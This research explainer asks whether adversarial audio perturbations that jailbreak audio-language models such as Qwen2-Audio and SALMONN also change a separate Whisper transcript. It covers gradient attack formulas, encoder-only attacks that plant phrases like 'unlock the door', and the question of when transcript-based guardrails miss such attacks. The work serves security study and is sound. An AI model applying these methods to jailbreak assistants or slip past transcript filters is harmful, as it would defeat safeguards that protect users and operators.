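# Do Adversarial Sounds Made for Audio-Language Models Also Fool a Separate Speech Recognizer?

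## Two models that hear the same recording

An audio-language model is a language model that takes in encoded audio directly, so a person can talk to it without other software first turning the speech into text. A speech recognizer only turns a recording into a transcript. Some voice services run both on the same recording. One is OpenAI's Realtime API, a service for spoken conversation with a model. According to its reference pages, the Realtime models take in audio directly while a recognizer transcribes the user's speech in a separate process, so the transcript may diverge somewhat from the model's interpretation. In a later guide, OpenAI (2025) names two of these recognizers, gpt-4o-transcribe and whisper-1, and says that relying on them commonly leads to errors and inconsistencies.

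An attacker can make the two differ much more. In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025), the researchers added a small computed change, called a perturbation, to a recording of a synthetic voice asking "How's the weather today?" Audio-language models given the altered recording often produced harmful text. Five people who listened to 66 such clips, without knowing what to expect, identified the spoken words every time. The researchers tested no standalone recognizer, so nobody knows whether one would have transcribed the question about the weather or something else.

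A perturbation transfers when it also affects a model other than the one the attacker computed it for. The question here is whether perturbations made for audio-language models transfer to a separate speech recognizer, and what that depends on.

### From sound wave to vectors

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, each giving the amplitude of the sound at one instant. Whisper, OpenAI's widely used open recognizer, works with 16,000 samples a second. It cuts the recording into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy of each window in 80 frequency bands (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). The later large-v3 version uses 128 bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which roughly matches human hearing, so they are narrow at low pitches and wide at high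 pitches. The logarithms of these energies form a grid called the log-mel spectrogram, with 100 columns for each second of sound.

A neural network called the encoder then turns the grid into a sequence of vectors. Its first layers halve the number of columns, and later layers update each vector using information from all the others. Whisper processes 30 seconds at a time, so 480,000 samples become 3,000 columns and then 1,500 vectors. In the large Whisper models, each vector has 1,280 numbers.

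In Whisper, a second network called the decoder converts the vectors into a transcript one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the audio and the tokens already produced, and in the simplest setting it picks the most probable one. The vocabulary also includes special tokens that don't represent sounds. These mark the language, the choice between transcription and translation, a segment without speech, and the end of the text.

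An audio-language model departs from this path after the encoder. *Voxtral* (2025) describes a pair of open models from the French company Mistral that take their encoder from Whisper large-v3, which produces 50 vectors a second. A small network called an adapter or projector merges these into 12.5 a second, and a language model reads the result together with any text prompt. Without the merging, half an hour of speech would fill 90,000 positions in the language model's input. The projector also has to match the size of the vectors to the language model's input. *Whisper-AuT* (2026) describes a captioning model in which a single linear layer turns Whisper's 1,280 numbers into the 3,584 that the language model takes as input. According to the *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (2024), Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba that many attack experiments use, also starts from the Whisper large-v3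 encoder and passes on one vector for every 40 milliseconds of sound.

*ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of the language model's input as $Z = [E_a; E_t]$, where $E_a$ is the sequence of audio vectors and $E_t$ is the sequence of vectors for the text prompt, joined end to end. The model predicts its reply from $Z$. *ALMGuard* calls Whisper the mainstream choice of encoder, so an audio-language model and a recognizer may share an encoder. But the language model never receives a transcript, so a perturbation can move the audio vectors in a way that changes the reply without bringing them closer to the vectors of any other spoken sentence.

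### Computing the perturbation

Every step from the samples to the output probabilities is differentiable, so one can calculate how a tiny change in any sample would change any output. Developers use this in training to adjust the model's weights to fit the data. An attacker uses it to adjust the recording instead, keeping the weights fixed.

The attacker begins with an ordinary recording, the carrier $x$, and a text $y$ that the model should produce. In a jailbreak, where the aim is to make a model comply with a request that its safety training should lead it to refuse, $y$ is usually the opening of a compliant answer. Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024), in *SpeechGuard*, an Amazon study, give the example of a spoken question about robbing a bank, with "Sure, here is how to rob a bank" as the target. A model that has started like this tends to carry on. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures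 how improbable the target still is, and its gradient gives, for every sample, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The attacker moves the perturbation $\delta$ a small step the other way and repeats:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta - \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta\, \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta), y))\big)$$

This procedure is projected gradient descent, where $f$ is the model, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps $\delta$ within a chosen limit $\epsilon$. Peri and colleagues took at most 100 steps of 0.00001 each, so no audio sample could change by more than 0.001, and they found that they could drop the limit $\epsilon$. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, ran 3,000 steps with a related optimizer against Qwen2-Audio.

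The same method also works on speech recognizers if the loss is changed. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, attacked Whisper in two ways. Their untargeted attack raised the loss on the correct transcript, and any transcription error counted as success. Their targeted attack lowered the loss on a sentence they chose, which is much harder because Whisper has to output that sentence.

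All of this requires white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through them. Anyone has such access to a model with downloadable weights. When a company offers its model only through an API, the attacker can compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and hope that it also works on the victim. A recognizer running alongside an audio-language model may be neither surrogate nor victim. Unless the attacker deliberately includes the recognizer's loss in the calculation, any change to its transcript is a side effect.

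Some attacks, such as the one in *GRM* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2026), perturb the spectrogram instead of the waveform. Such a change reaches a second model only if someone converts the altered spectrogram back into sound.

### How large the change is

One of the two main ways researchers limit a perturbation is to cap its amplitude. The cap is written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, which means that no sample may change by more than $\epsilon$, on a scale where the waveform runs from −1 to 1. Chen and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.01. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* allowed 0.2, twenty times as much, and acknowledges that listeners may notice distortion, though they still understand the words.

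The other is the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the perturbation with the carrier over the whole recording:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20\,\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}\ \text{decibels}$$

A higher ratio means a fainter perturbation. At 40 decibels the carrier has 10,000 times the energy of the perturbation, and at 60 decibels it has a million times. A given maximum amplitude doesn't correspond to a fixed number of decibels, because the ratio also depends on how loud the carrier is. On the recordings that Olivier and Raj used, a maximum amplitude of 0.1 came to about 15 decibels on average, 0.005 to about 38, and 0.0015 to about 49.

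A faint perturbation computed for a particular model can do more damage than much louder random noise. Peri and colleagues attacked four of their own models with perturbations at signal-to-noise ratios of 62 to 68 decibels and succeeded in 93% to 97% of cases. Random noise at 30 decibels, which has over a thousand times the energy, succeeded in at most 7.3%, even with three tries per recording. Speech recognizers show the same contrast. In Olivier and Raj's tests, white noise as strong as the speech itself made Whisper's medium model get 36.5% of words wrong, while a computed perturbation with about 3,000 times less energy made it get 49.5% wrong. So the damage comes from a pattern fitted to one particular model. A transfer experiment tests whether that pattern also affects a second model more than other equally faint noise does.

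### Measuring errors and successes

The standard measure for a transcript is the word error rate:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{\text{substitutions} + \text{deletions} + \text{insertions}}{\text{words spoken}}$$

If someone says "turn off the kitchen lights" and the recognizer outputs "turn of the chicken lights", two of the five words are wrong and the word error rate is 40%. Extra words also count as errors, so the rate can exceed 100%. One of the smallest Whisper models reached 115% under Olivier and Raj's attack.

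Word error rate counts harmless differences of style as errors. Radford and colleagues found that standardizing the text before scoring cut the rate by up to half on several datasets. The measure also weighs all words equally, so losing "not" raises the rate as much as losing "the". The rate on a perturbed recording therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate on the same recording before the attack.

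Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model gives the output the attacker wanted. This is easy to check when the attacker wants a recognizer to output an exact sentence. Olivier and Raj counted only perfect matches, and only with perturbations at 30 decibels or fainter. For jailbreaks, another language model usually classifies each reply as harmful or not. Chen and colleagues played 520 spoken harmful requests to Qwen2-Audio, and by their judge's count the attack success rate rose from 0.008 without the perturbation to 0.767 with it.

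One of the researchers checked the judge by labelling 120 of the replies to perturbed recordings by hand. The judge had wrongly flagged 2 of 21 harmless replies and missed 13 of 99 harmful ones, which suggests a true rate closer to 0.87. On a subset of 50 requests, a different judge model gave a rate of 0.64, while the first gave 0.76. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* reports average success rates of 46%, 59% and 75% from three automatic evaluators on the same set of requests. Papers also define success differently. Peri and colleagues count a reply as a jailbreak only if it is both unsafe and relevant to the question. A gap of ten or twenty points between two papers may therefore be due entirely to scoring.

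### What the recognizer may write

A recognizer given a perturbed recording may write the spoken words, garbled words, the attacker's chosen words, or nothing. In the weather example, a correct transcript would be the question about the weather, and a garbled one might be similar-sounding nonsense.

Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Audio Adversarial Examples* that they could take any recording and produce another, over 99.9% similar, that the recognizer DeepSpeech would transcribe as any phrase they chose. Olivier and Raj did the same to Whisper with the sentence "OK Google, browse to evil.com". They tried only 17 recordings and succeeded on 53% to 100% of them, depending on the model.

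In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) made Whisper return empty transcripts by placing a noise-like sound of 0.64 seconds before ordinary speech. The sound makes Whisper's end-of-text marker the most probable first token, so the decoder stops before writing a word. They computed one sound for each of eight Whisper models, and the same sound produced an empty transcript for more than 97% of the recordings given to that model. A random sound of the same length had no effect.

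Word error rate separates these outcomes poorly. An empty transcript scores exactly 100%, and the attacker's chosen sentence can score the same as gibberish. In all these cases, the researchers computed their sounds on the recognizer itself or on one of the same kind. They showed that each outcome is possible, but not that a perturbation made for an audio-language model would cause it.

An adversarial perturbation can transfer by making a second audio-language model comply with a harmful request, or by making a speech recognizer write something other than the spoken words. Only the second kind of transfer can happen to a recognizer, which has no refusals to overcome, and neither kind implies the other. Wang and colleagues' universal perturbation, a single pattern for every recording, jailbroke Qwen2-Audio on 92.31% of test requests. When they applied it to ordinary speech and asked the same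 model for a transcript, the word error rate rose only from 3.03% to 3.59%. A cruder version that covered all frequency bands jailbroke the model on 76.92% of requests but raised the word error rate to 25.46%.

This evidence suggests an answer but doesn't settle the question, because the transcripts came from the attacked model rather than a separate recognizer. Wang and colleagues also deliberately chose frequency bands that matter little to Whisper's transcription. An attacker who doesn't restrict the sound to those bands might disrupt transcription more.

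The distinction matters in practice because some systems use a transcript for safety, either giving it to the language model in place of the audio or checking it while the audio goes through. LiteLLM, a program that passes requests between applications and model providers, documents the second approach in *Realtime API Guardrails*. A filter reads the transcript of each spoken turn, and the model may reply only if the filter finds nothing wrong. LiteLLM has to switch off automatic replies for this to work because the transcript can arrive after the model has begun to answer, according to OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*.

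## What the perturbation is computed to change

An end-to-end attack computes a perturbation through the audio-language model's encoder and language model to raise the probability of a chosen reply. An encoder-only attack uses the encoder alone and makes its output resemble its output for a chosen spoken phrase. A recognizer with the same encoder should be much more likely to change its transcript under an encoder-only attack than under an end-to-end attack.

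### The two objectives

Let $E$ be the encoder and $P$ the probability that the language model assigns to a text, given the encoder's output. For a carrier $x$, a perturbation $\delta$ and a wanted reply $y$, the loss that an end-to-end attack minimizes is then

$$-\log P\big(y \mid E(x+\delta)\big)$$

Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *I am bad*, used this objective against SALMONN, an open audio-language model from Tsinghua University and ByteDance. They used 66 derogatory sentences as targets instead of a single reply. They left the text prompt empty during the calculation so that the finished sound would work with many different prompts.

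Nothing in this loss refers to spoken words, so the encoder's output needn't resemble that of any speech.

In an encoder-only attack, the attacker records or synthesizes the chosen phrase, $x^*$, and runs it through the encoder. The perturbation then has to bring the carrier's vectors into line with the phrase's vectors. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, compare them one by one:

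$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\Big(1-\cos\big(E(x+\delta)_t,\;E(x^*)_t\big)\Big)$$

$E(\cdot)_t$ is the $t$-th of the encoder's $L$ output vectors, and $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The loss is therefore zero when every vector has the same direction as its counterpart, whatever their lengths.

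The language model doesn't appear in this formula, so the attacker needs neither its weights nor its gradients. That matters when a company combines a public encoder with a private language model. Ziv and colleagues also found that the calculation needed 7.8 gigabytes of memory, against 15.5 for an end-to-end attack on the same graphics card, and ran 3.7 times as fast.

In an untargeted version, the attacker pushes the encoder's output away from its value on the clean recording, in no particular direction.

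### When two readers share an encoder

Suppose that a language model and Whisper's decoder both take their input from the same encoder. Call each of them a reader of that encoder. For a small perturbation, the encoder's output shifts by approximately $J\delta$:

$$E(x+\delta) \approx E(x) + J\delta$$

$J$ is the Jacobian, a matrix whose entries give the rate at which each number in the output changes with each sample of the recording. Both readers receive the same shift, but they may respond to it very differently. Let $a$ be the gradient of the language model's log-probability for the attacker's reply, and $r$ the gradient of the decoder's loss on the correct transcript, both taken with respect to the encoder's output. To first order,

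$$\text{change in the reply's log-probability} \approx a \cdot J\delta, \qquad \text{change in the transcript's loss} \approx r \cdot J\delta$$

Each product picks out the part of the shift that lies along that reader's gradient.

Suppose an encoder outputs only two numbers, and a perturbation shifts them by (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. If a model that takes these numbers as input has gradient (0.6, 0.8), the effect is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, the largest possible for a shift of this length. With gradient (0.8, −0.6), the effect is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so the model's output doesn't change. With gradient (1, 0), the effect is 0.6. If the speech recognizer's decoder had gradient (−0.6, −0.8), the perturbation would make the correct transcript more probable. Even with a shared encoder, then, the perturbation transfers only if the gradients of the language model and the decoder point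 in similar directions.

The attacker can't choose the shift freely, however, but only the change to the samples. With respect to the samples, the two gradients are $J^\top a$ and $J^\top r$. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived what this implies for a perturbation of limited energy. They compared the damage that it does to a second model with the damage from the best perturbation against that second model. To first order, the ratio is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. They worked with pairs of classifiers trained for the same task, but the algebra carries over to two readers of one encoder:

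$$\text{relative effect} = \frac{(J^\top a)\cdot(J^\top r)}{\|J^\top a\|\;\|J^\top r\|}$$

The encoder can partly align the readers' gradients with respect to the audio samples even when their gradients at the encoder's output are perpendicular. Suppose a recording has just two samples, and the encoder doubles the first and leaves the second unchanged. If the readers' gradients at the encoder's output are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), their sample gradients are (1.2, 0.8) and (1.6, −0.6), which have a cosine of about 0.58. Both readers are most sensitive to the sample that the encoder amplifies, so an attack on either one disturbs the other. This is a reason to expect some transfer between readers that share an encoder, even when they perform different tasks.

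Demontis and colleagues also find that a target with larger gradients is more vulnerable, whichever surrogate the attacker used. They find that perturbations transfer less well from a surrogate whose loss would change a lot if it were trained on another sample of the same data, because the attack may exploit a quirk of that surrogate.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) analyses an attack on one network's internal representation when a second network has the same representation, randomly rotated. The fraction of the harm that carries over is again a cosine, and its average size is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$, where $H$ is the number of dimensions. The same formula applies to any two unrelated directions, so it also estimates how closely two readers would align by accident. The average is 0.64 in two dimensions, but about 0.02 for the 1,280 numbers in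 a single vector from a large Whisper encoder. Accidental overlap is therefore far smaller in a real encoder than the two-dimensional example suggests.

But a language model and a speech decoder both have to extract words from the same vectors, so their alignment is presumably well above the random value. Neither of these two studies measured it. Wang and colleagues' universal perturbation jailbroke Qwen2-Audio on most requests while barely affecting its transcripts, which suggests that the alignment can also be low, at least in frequency bands that matter little to transcription.

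The first-order argument describes small shifts, but attacks take hundreds or thousands of steps and recompute the gradient at each one. For image classifiers, *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) reports that the gradients of the attacked model and the victim can grow more different after the first few steps. If the gradients of a language model and a speech decoder diverged in a similar way, transfer would be weaker than the initial cosine predicts. A perturbation may also raise the decoder's loss somewhat without changing the transcript, because a decoder that always picks the most probable token changes a word only when another token becomes more probable than the correct one.

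### Imitating a phrase for every reader

An encoder-only attack that imitates a phrase doesn't rely on any such alignment. If $E(x+\delta)$ equaled $E(x^*)$, every reader would receive the same input as when someone speaks the phrase. Whisper's decoder would transcribe the phrase, and a language model would respond as if the user had said it. This holds for large shifts as well as small ones.

In practice the match is only approximate, so each reader's output depends on how sensitive that reader is to the remaining difference, which in turn depends on its gradients. The cosine loss also ignores the lengths of the vectors, which some readers may use.

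Ziv and colleagues tested the attack on Qwen2-Audio with three target phrases. For each phrase, they computed one universal perturbation on a set of audiobook recordings, allowing no sample to change by more than 0.02. They added each perturbation to 1,000 recordings from each of three other collections: MInDS-14 (telephone-style speech in American, British and Australian accents), a difficult part of the audiobook corpus LibriSpeech, and Speech Commands (one-second keywords). They counted an attempt as successful only if the model's transcription matched the target phrase exactly, ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing. For "Hey Qwen", they also accepted spellings such as "quinn".

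| Recordings | "Hey Qwen" | "Unlock the door" | "I will delete your data" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MInDS-14 | 78.1% | 97.7% | 92.0% |
| LibriSpeech | 79.4% | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| Speech Commands | 61.0% | 85.5% | 93.6% |
| Average | 72.8% | 92.6% | 91.5% |

Random noise with the same maximum amplitude never produced a target phrase, in five independent draws.

These rates are high for so strict a criterion. The attack didn't use the language model or its gradients to compute the perturbation, yet the model still wrote the phrase that the attacker had imitated. This supports the argument above, though only for one language model. Success here means that the model transcribed the phrase, so the experiment doesn't show that a voice assistant built on Qwen2-Audio would act on it, for example by unlocking a door.

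Ziv and colleagues argue that the danger is much wider because many audio-language models reuse the same open encoder, but they give no measurements of this. They attacked only Qwen2-Audio and didn't test the perturbed recordings on any standalone recognizer, not even Whisper large-v3, which Qwen2-Audio's encoder comes from. They compared their method with an end-to-end attack only on the computing resources required, so their results don't show which objective succeeds more often.

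If the attack carried over to Whisper, the transcript would contain "unlock the door" in place of the words the person spoke. That transcript would misreport the speech but correctly show what the audio-language model had received. There is no reason to expect such a transcript from an end-to-end attack, because its loss does not require vectors that resemble a phrase.

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the adversarial vulnerability of speech self-supervised learning*, attacked wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, two encoders that learn from unlabelled speech. They kept each encoder fixed and trained separate small models on top of it for nine tasks, including transcription, speaker identification and recognizing the intent of a command. Their untargeted attack pushed the encoder's output away from its value for the clean audio. It used no information about the nine models, including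 the weights they used to combine the encoder's layers.

Performance fell on all nine tasks with both encoders. On recordings that the clean systems had transcribed perfectly, the word error rate rose to 19.2% with wav2vec 2.0 and 26.8% with HuBERT. With random noise of the same strength, it stayed below 0.5%. Accuracy fell from 100% to 55.7% and 69.7% for intent recognition, and to 81.3% and 76.3% for speaker identification. When Wu and colleagues computed the perturbation on one encoder and applied it to the other, the word error rate reached only 5.5% and 1.9%.

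Disturbing a fixed encoder harmed every reader tested, and most of the effect was specific to that encoder. The test used only 100 recordings at a time, in three repetitions, and pushing vectors away from their original positions is a much less specific goal than imitating a phrase. Nobody has yet run an equivalent test of Ziv and colleagues' perturbations on a second reader.

### Further training of the encoder

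This assumes that both models use identical encoder weights. A developer who copies Whisper's encoder may keep training it together with the language model, which makes the copy a different function, $E'$. The same perturbation then causes the shift $J'\delta$ instead of $J\delta$. An encoder-only attack has a further problem, because the target vectors for the spoken phrase also change, to $E'(x^*)$, and a perturbation fitted to the old vectors may not come close to the new ones.

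How well a perturbation transfers depends on how far the training has moved the encoder. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) computed untargeted perturbations on four public recognizers, at signal-to-noise ratios of at least 27 decibels, and applied them to versions they had fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. On Polish, the public Whisper large-v3-turbo had a word error rate of 13.4% on clean speech and 128.0% on perturbed speech. The fine-tuned version had 9.6% on clean speech and 68.4% on the same perturbed recordings. Fine-tuning cut the error rate on perturbed speech by almost half, but the transcripts were still useless.

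The protection varied a good deal between models. For wav2vec 2.0 on Portuguese, fine-tuning lowered the error rate under attack only from 117.2% to 109.9%. Averaged over all models and languages, the perturbations raised the fine-tuned recognizers' word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. These figures can't isolate the encoder's contribution, since fine-tuning can also change how the rest of the recognizer responds to the encoder's output. They also concern attacks that only need to cause errors, whereas making a retrained model produce one particular phrase requires a much closer match.

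Attacks on text models can also carry over between fine-tuned versions of the same model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 3B on three datasets and saved versions along the way, for a total of 13 related models including the original. It then jailbroke several of these with soft prompts, which are computed vectors inserted directly into a model's input that don't correspond to any text. Many of the soft prompts worked just as well on the related models. Soft prompts mostly failed to transfer between independently developed models.

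The difference matched how similar the models' internal vectors were. For the same text, the average cosine similarity between two fine-tuned versions exceeded 0.9, while between independently developed models it was below 0.05. But the longest of these fine-tuning runs lasted 800 steps, and training an encoder to work with a new language model could take far longer and change the encoder more. The practical test would be to run the same speech through Whisper's encoder and the audio-language model's copy, and compare the vectors before assuming that an attack will transfer.

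### Speech inside jailbreak sounds

An end-to-end attack might produce a spoken phrase even though it isn't given one as a target. If a language model is more likely to produce hateful text after hateful speech, the attack could lower its loss by producing vectors that resemble those of hateful speech. Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins looked for this in SALMONN, which uses Whisper's encoder for speech and the BEATs encoder for sounds in general. While computing each jailbreak, they regularly recorded Whisper's transcript of the sound and the labels BEATs gave it.

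With no limit on the perturbation, hostile speech appeared in the transcripts. One carrier was the opening of a song, which Whisper first transcribed as "Perfect Love". After 100 rounds of optimization, the transcript began "I'm a bigot man!" Another carrier was a recording of a boy asking for the highest mountain in the world. After 500 rounds, Whisper transcribed it as "Human is the hate that's mounting in the world." Many of the transcripts were in the first person, although people heard only unintelligible noise. For the song, the most likely BEATs labels eventually included "speech" as well as music and static.

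A recognizer would therefore sometimes reveal this sort of jailbreak, but its transcript isn't a reliable sign even here. After 1,000 rounds, which the researchers report was the most effective number for that carrier, Whisper's transcript of the song had become just a harmless phrase, "I'm thinking about it", repeated.

The paper also makes the perturbations harder to notice by capping their amplitude, confining the change to certain frequencies, or leaving the carrier unchanged and placing a short sound before it. In these cases, the transcripts stayed correct throughout the optimization. The jailbreaks' reported attack success rate ranged from 7% to 40%.

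The lower end of that range means little, because unoptimized random noise reached 8%. The main test had 60 prompts, so the difference between 7% and 8% is about one reply. The averages for the three methods, between 14% and 17.7%, are also not far above noise. The stronger cases are more convincing. The mountain question succeeded on 34 of the 60 prompts (56.7%), above the range the paper states, with no sample changed by more than 0.001. An automatic judge decided what counted as a success, and its instructions covered misinformation and political opinions as well as hateful or dangerous text.

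Poorly aligned gradients would produce this pattern, in which a faint perturbation changes the language model's reply but not the decoder's words, and an unlimited perturbation moves the vectors far enough to change both. Another possible explanation is SALMONN's second encoder, BEATs. Whisper's decoder never receives the output of BEATs, so a faint perturbation could act mainly through BEATs and barely change the vectors that the decoder uses. Repeating the experiment on a model with only a Whisper encoder would distinguish between the two explanations.

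The study presents the transcripts as examples and gives no word error rates, so it doesn't show how often, or by how much, the perturbations changed Whisper's output. Whisper is also related to one of the attacked model's own encoders, and a recognizer of another design might have picked up less of the hidden speech, or none.

### Both objectives against one recognizer

In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of objective on VideoLLaMA2, a model that answers questions about videos with sound, and then measured the effect on a standalone recognizer. All their attacks were untargeted and succeeded when they turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The end-to-end objective lowered the probability of the correct answer, while the encoder objective pushed the audio vectors away from the directions they had for the clean audio. On a set of multiple-choice questions,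 the end-to-end attack succeeded in 10.3% of cases and the encoder attack in 89.1%.

The low figure for the end-to-end objective reflects one optimization run more than the objective, so it does not show a decisive advantage for attacking the encoder. In the paper's appendix, the same objective reached 93.2% after a longer run with more training examples, and 87.0% in another run with fewer examples and more steps.

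Hussain and colleagues then added the perturbations to LibriSpeech recordings and transcribed the altered recordings with Whisper large-v2. The end-to-end perturbation raised the word error rate by 97 percentage points and the encoder perturbation by 96. Perturbations computed to alter the language model's attention or its internal states raised the rate by only 4 to 10 points.

The researchers conclude that Whisper responds mainly to the amount of distortion and hardly at all to the objective. By the paper's measure, the end-to-end perturbation had about 14 times the energy of the original sound, and the encoder perturbation had about 1.5 times. At those levels, a recognizer may fail simply because noise covers the speech.

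Loudness doesn't explain all of the results, though. A perturbation computed to draw the model's attention away from the video had about 1.3 times the energy of the original sound, not much less than the encoder perturbation, but it raised the word error rate by only 10 points. One that combined all the objectives had more than four times the energy of the original sound and raised the rate by 49 points, about half as much as the quieter encoder perturbation did. Some property of the encoder perturbation, such as the frequencies it occupies, evidently made it disrupt Whisper more than its energy alone would suggest. The study didn't test random noise with the same energy and frequency content, which would have shown whether the adversarial pattern itself was responsible. The researchers used Whisper as an outside system and didn't choose it for sharing an encoder with VideoLLaMA2, so its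 errors can't test the prediction about systems that use the same encoder.

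## Recognizers and encoders descended from the same weights

Developers often build an audio-language model by starting with the encoder of a public speech recognizer, usually Whisper, and training it further. A separate recognizer processing the same recording may have an encoder identical to the model's, a related one, or one that shares only the spectrogram with it. The chance that a perturbation transfers depends on which encoder the recognizer has.

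### Degrees of shared lineage

Two encoders are most closely related when one is an exact copy of the other. If the developer freezes the copied weights, so that training never changes them, both encoders produce the same vectors for every recording, perturbed or not. Any difference in how the two systems respond must then come from the language model and the recognizer's decoder.

If the developer trains the copy further, its weights diverge from the original's. Technical reports describe such an encoder as "initialized from" Whisper whether it was later trained on an hour of speech or on millions of hours, so the phrase doesn't indicate how much the weights have changed.

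Models of different sizes within a family are less closely related. Whisper's original sizes run from 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters, and their layers have different widths, so one size can't simply reuse another's weights, though they share a design and largely the same training data. Even two Whisper models of the same size may be related mainly through data. According to *End-to-End Transformer-based Automatic Speech Recognition for Northern Kurdish* (2024), OpenAI used large-v2 to label additional speech for large-v3, which brought the training set to five million hours. Large-v2 also divides the spectrogram into 80 bands and large-v3 into 128, so at least their first layers must differ.

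Some encoders and recognizers share only the step that computes the spectrogram, and everything after it was developed separately. This step has no trained weights, so two models with the same settings get exactly the same grid of numbers from a perturbed recording. Recognizers that take in the raw waveform, such as wav2vec 2.0, don't share even this step.

### Where recent audio-language models fall

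Six of the seven models below have encoders descended from Whisper, but none of the six is known to use Whisper's weights unchanged.

| Model | Year | Starting point of the encoder | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 2023 | Whisper large-v2 | Trainable |
| Qwen2-Audio | 2024 | Whisper large-v3 | Trainable |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 2025 | Whisper | Trained with the adapter |
| Kimi-Audio | 2025 | Whisper large-v3 | Frozen at first, then trained |
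| Voxtral | 2025 | Whisper large-v3 | Frozen at first, probably trained later |
| Qwen3-Omni | 2025 | New encoder | Trained with the language model |
| HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni | 2026 | Qwen2-Audio's encoder | Frozen |

The *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025) gives the clearest account of further training. It describes an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's developers kept the Whisper encoder frozen for about the first 20% of pretraining, then trained it with the rest of the model. Pretraining used 585 billion audio tokens at 12.5 per second, or about 13 million hours of sound, so the encoder may have trained on up to 10 million hours after they unfroze it.

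Kimi-Audio has a second input path, in which a separate network built on Whisper's encoder design converts the sound into discrete tokens. The model adds the vectors for these tokens to those from the main encoder. A small perturbation changes a discrete token only if it pushes the underlying vector closer to a different entry in the token list. An attack on Kimi-Audio may therefore work through either path, and Whisper's decoder receives input from neither path.

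*Voxtral* describes training only the adapter during the first pass over the training data, with the encoder and language model frozen. It calls this pass a warm-up, which implies that the encoder was trained afterwards. The *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* lists the encoder's parameters as trainable but doesn't say how much each training stage changed them. Another open model, Nvidia's Audio Flamingo 3, also starts from Whisper large-v3, according to *ChildVox* (2026), a benchmark of children's speech.

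The audio encoder in Naver's HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni is more closely related to Qwen2-Audio's than to Whisper's. According to *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), the developers adopted the encoder from the Qwen2-Audio work and kept it frozen throughout training. If they took the finished Qwen2-Audio encoder, a perturbation that makes its output resemble "unlock the door" should have the same effect in HyperCLOVA. The model's reply could still differ, because HyperCLOVA also uses discrete audio tokens and has a different language model. Ziv and colleagues, who computed such perturbations for Qwen2-Audio, didn't test HyperCLOVA.

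Alibaba's Qwen series shows that models with similar names can have encoders of different lineage. *Qwen-Audio* (2023) started from Whisper large-v2 with an 80-band spectrogram. Qwen2-Audio moved to large-v3 and 128 bands, and Qwen2.5-Omni kept a Whisper encoder. For Qwen3-Omni, the developers replaced it with AuT, an encoder they trained from scratch on 20 million hours of audio. Studies such as *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026), on sarcasm detection, evaluate Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni side by side.

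The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) gives the same spectrogram settings as Qwen2-Audio, including the 128 bands. But AuT shortens the sequence eightfold before its attention layers, compared with twofold in Whisper, and its attention covers windows of one to eight seconds rather than Whisper's whole 30-second segment. Shared weights therefore give no reason to expect an attack on Qwen3-Omni to affect Whisper more than it affects any other recognizer that uses this spectrogram.

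But Qwen3-Omni does have a closely related recognizer. The developers trained AuT together with a decoder, and 90% of the training data was for speech recognition. A recognizer built on AuT would be related to Qwen3-Omni in the same way that Whisper is related to Qwen2-Audio. An operator has a better case for using Whisper as an independent check with Qwen3-Omni than with Qwen2-Audio.

Two projects from 2026 make it harder to count the encoders descended from Whisper. *Whisper-AuT* fine-tunes Whisper's encoder on a data mixture like AuT's, for use in other audio-language models. Despite the name, its weights come from Whisper, not AuT. *UniWhisper* trains a large-v3 encoder and a small adapter while the language model stays frozen. The Qwen3-Omni developers dropped a similar stage that they had used for Qwen2.5-Omni, because the encoder may learn to compensate for the language model's limitations.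 Such training could move an encoder away from Whisper in ways that affect whether adversarial sounds transfer, but neither 2026 project measured this.

Models can also be related through their training labels. Whisper large-v3 transcribed the English speech in Kimi-Audio's pretraining data, so Kimi-Audio started from Whisper's weights and also learned partly from its transcripts. It is unknown whether learning from another model's transcripts also passes on that model's adversarial weaknesses.

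### Whisper's own weakness

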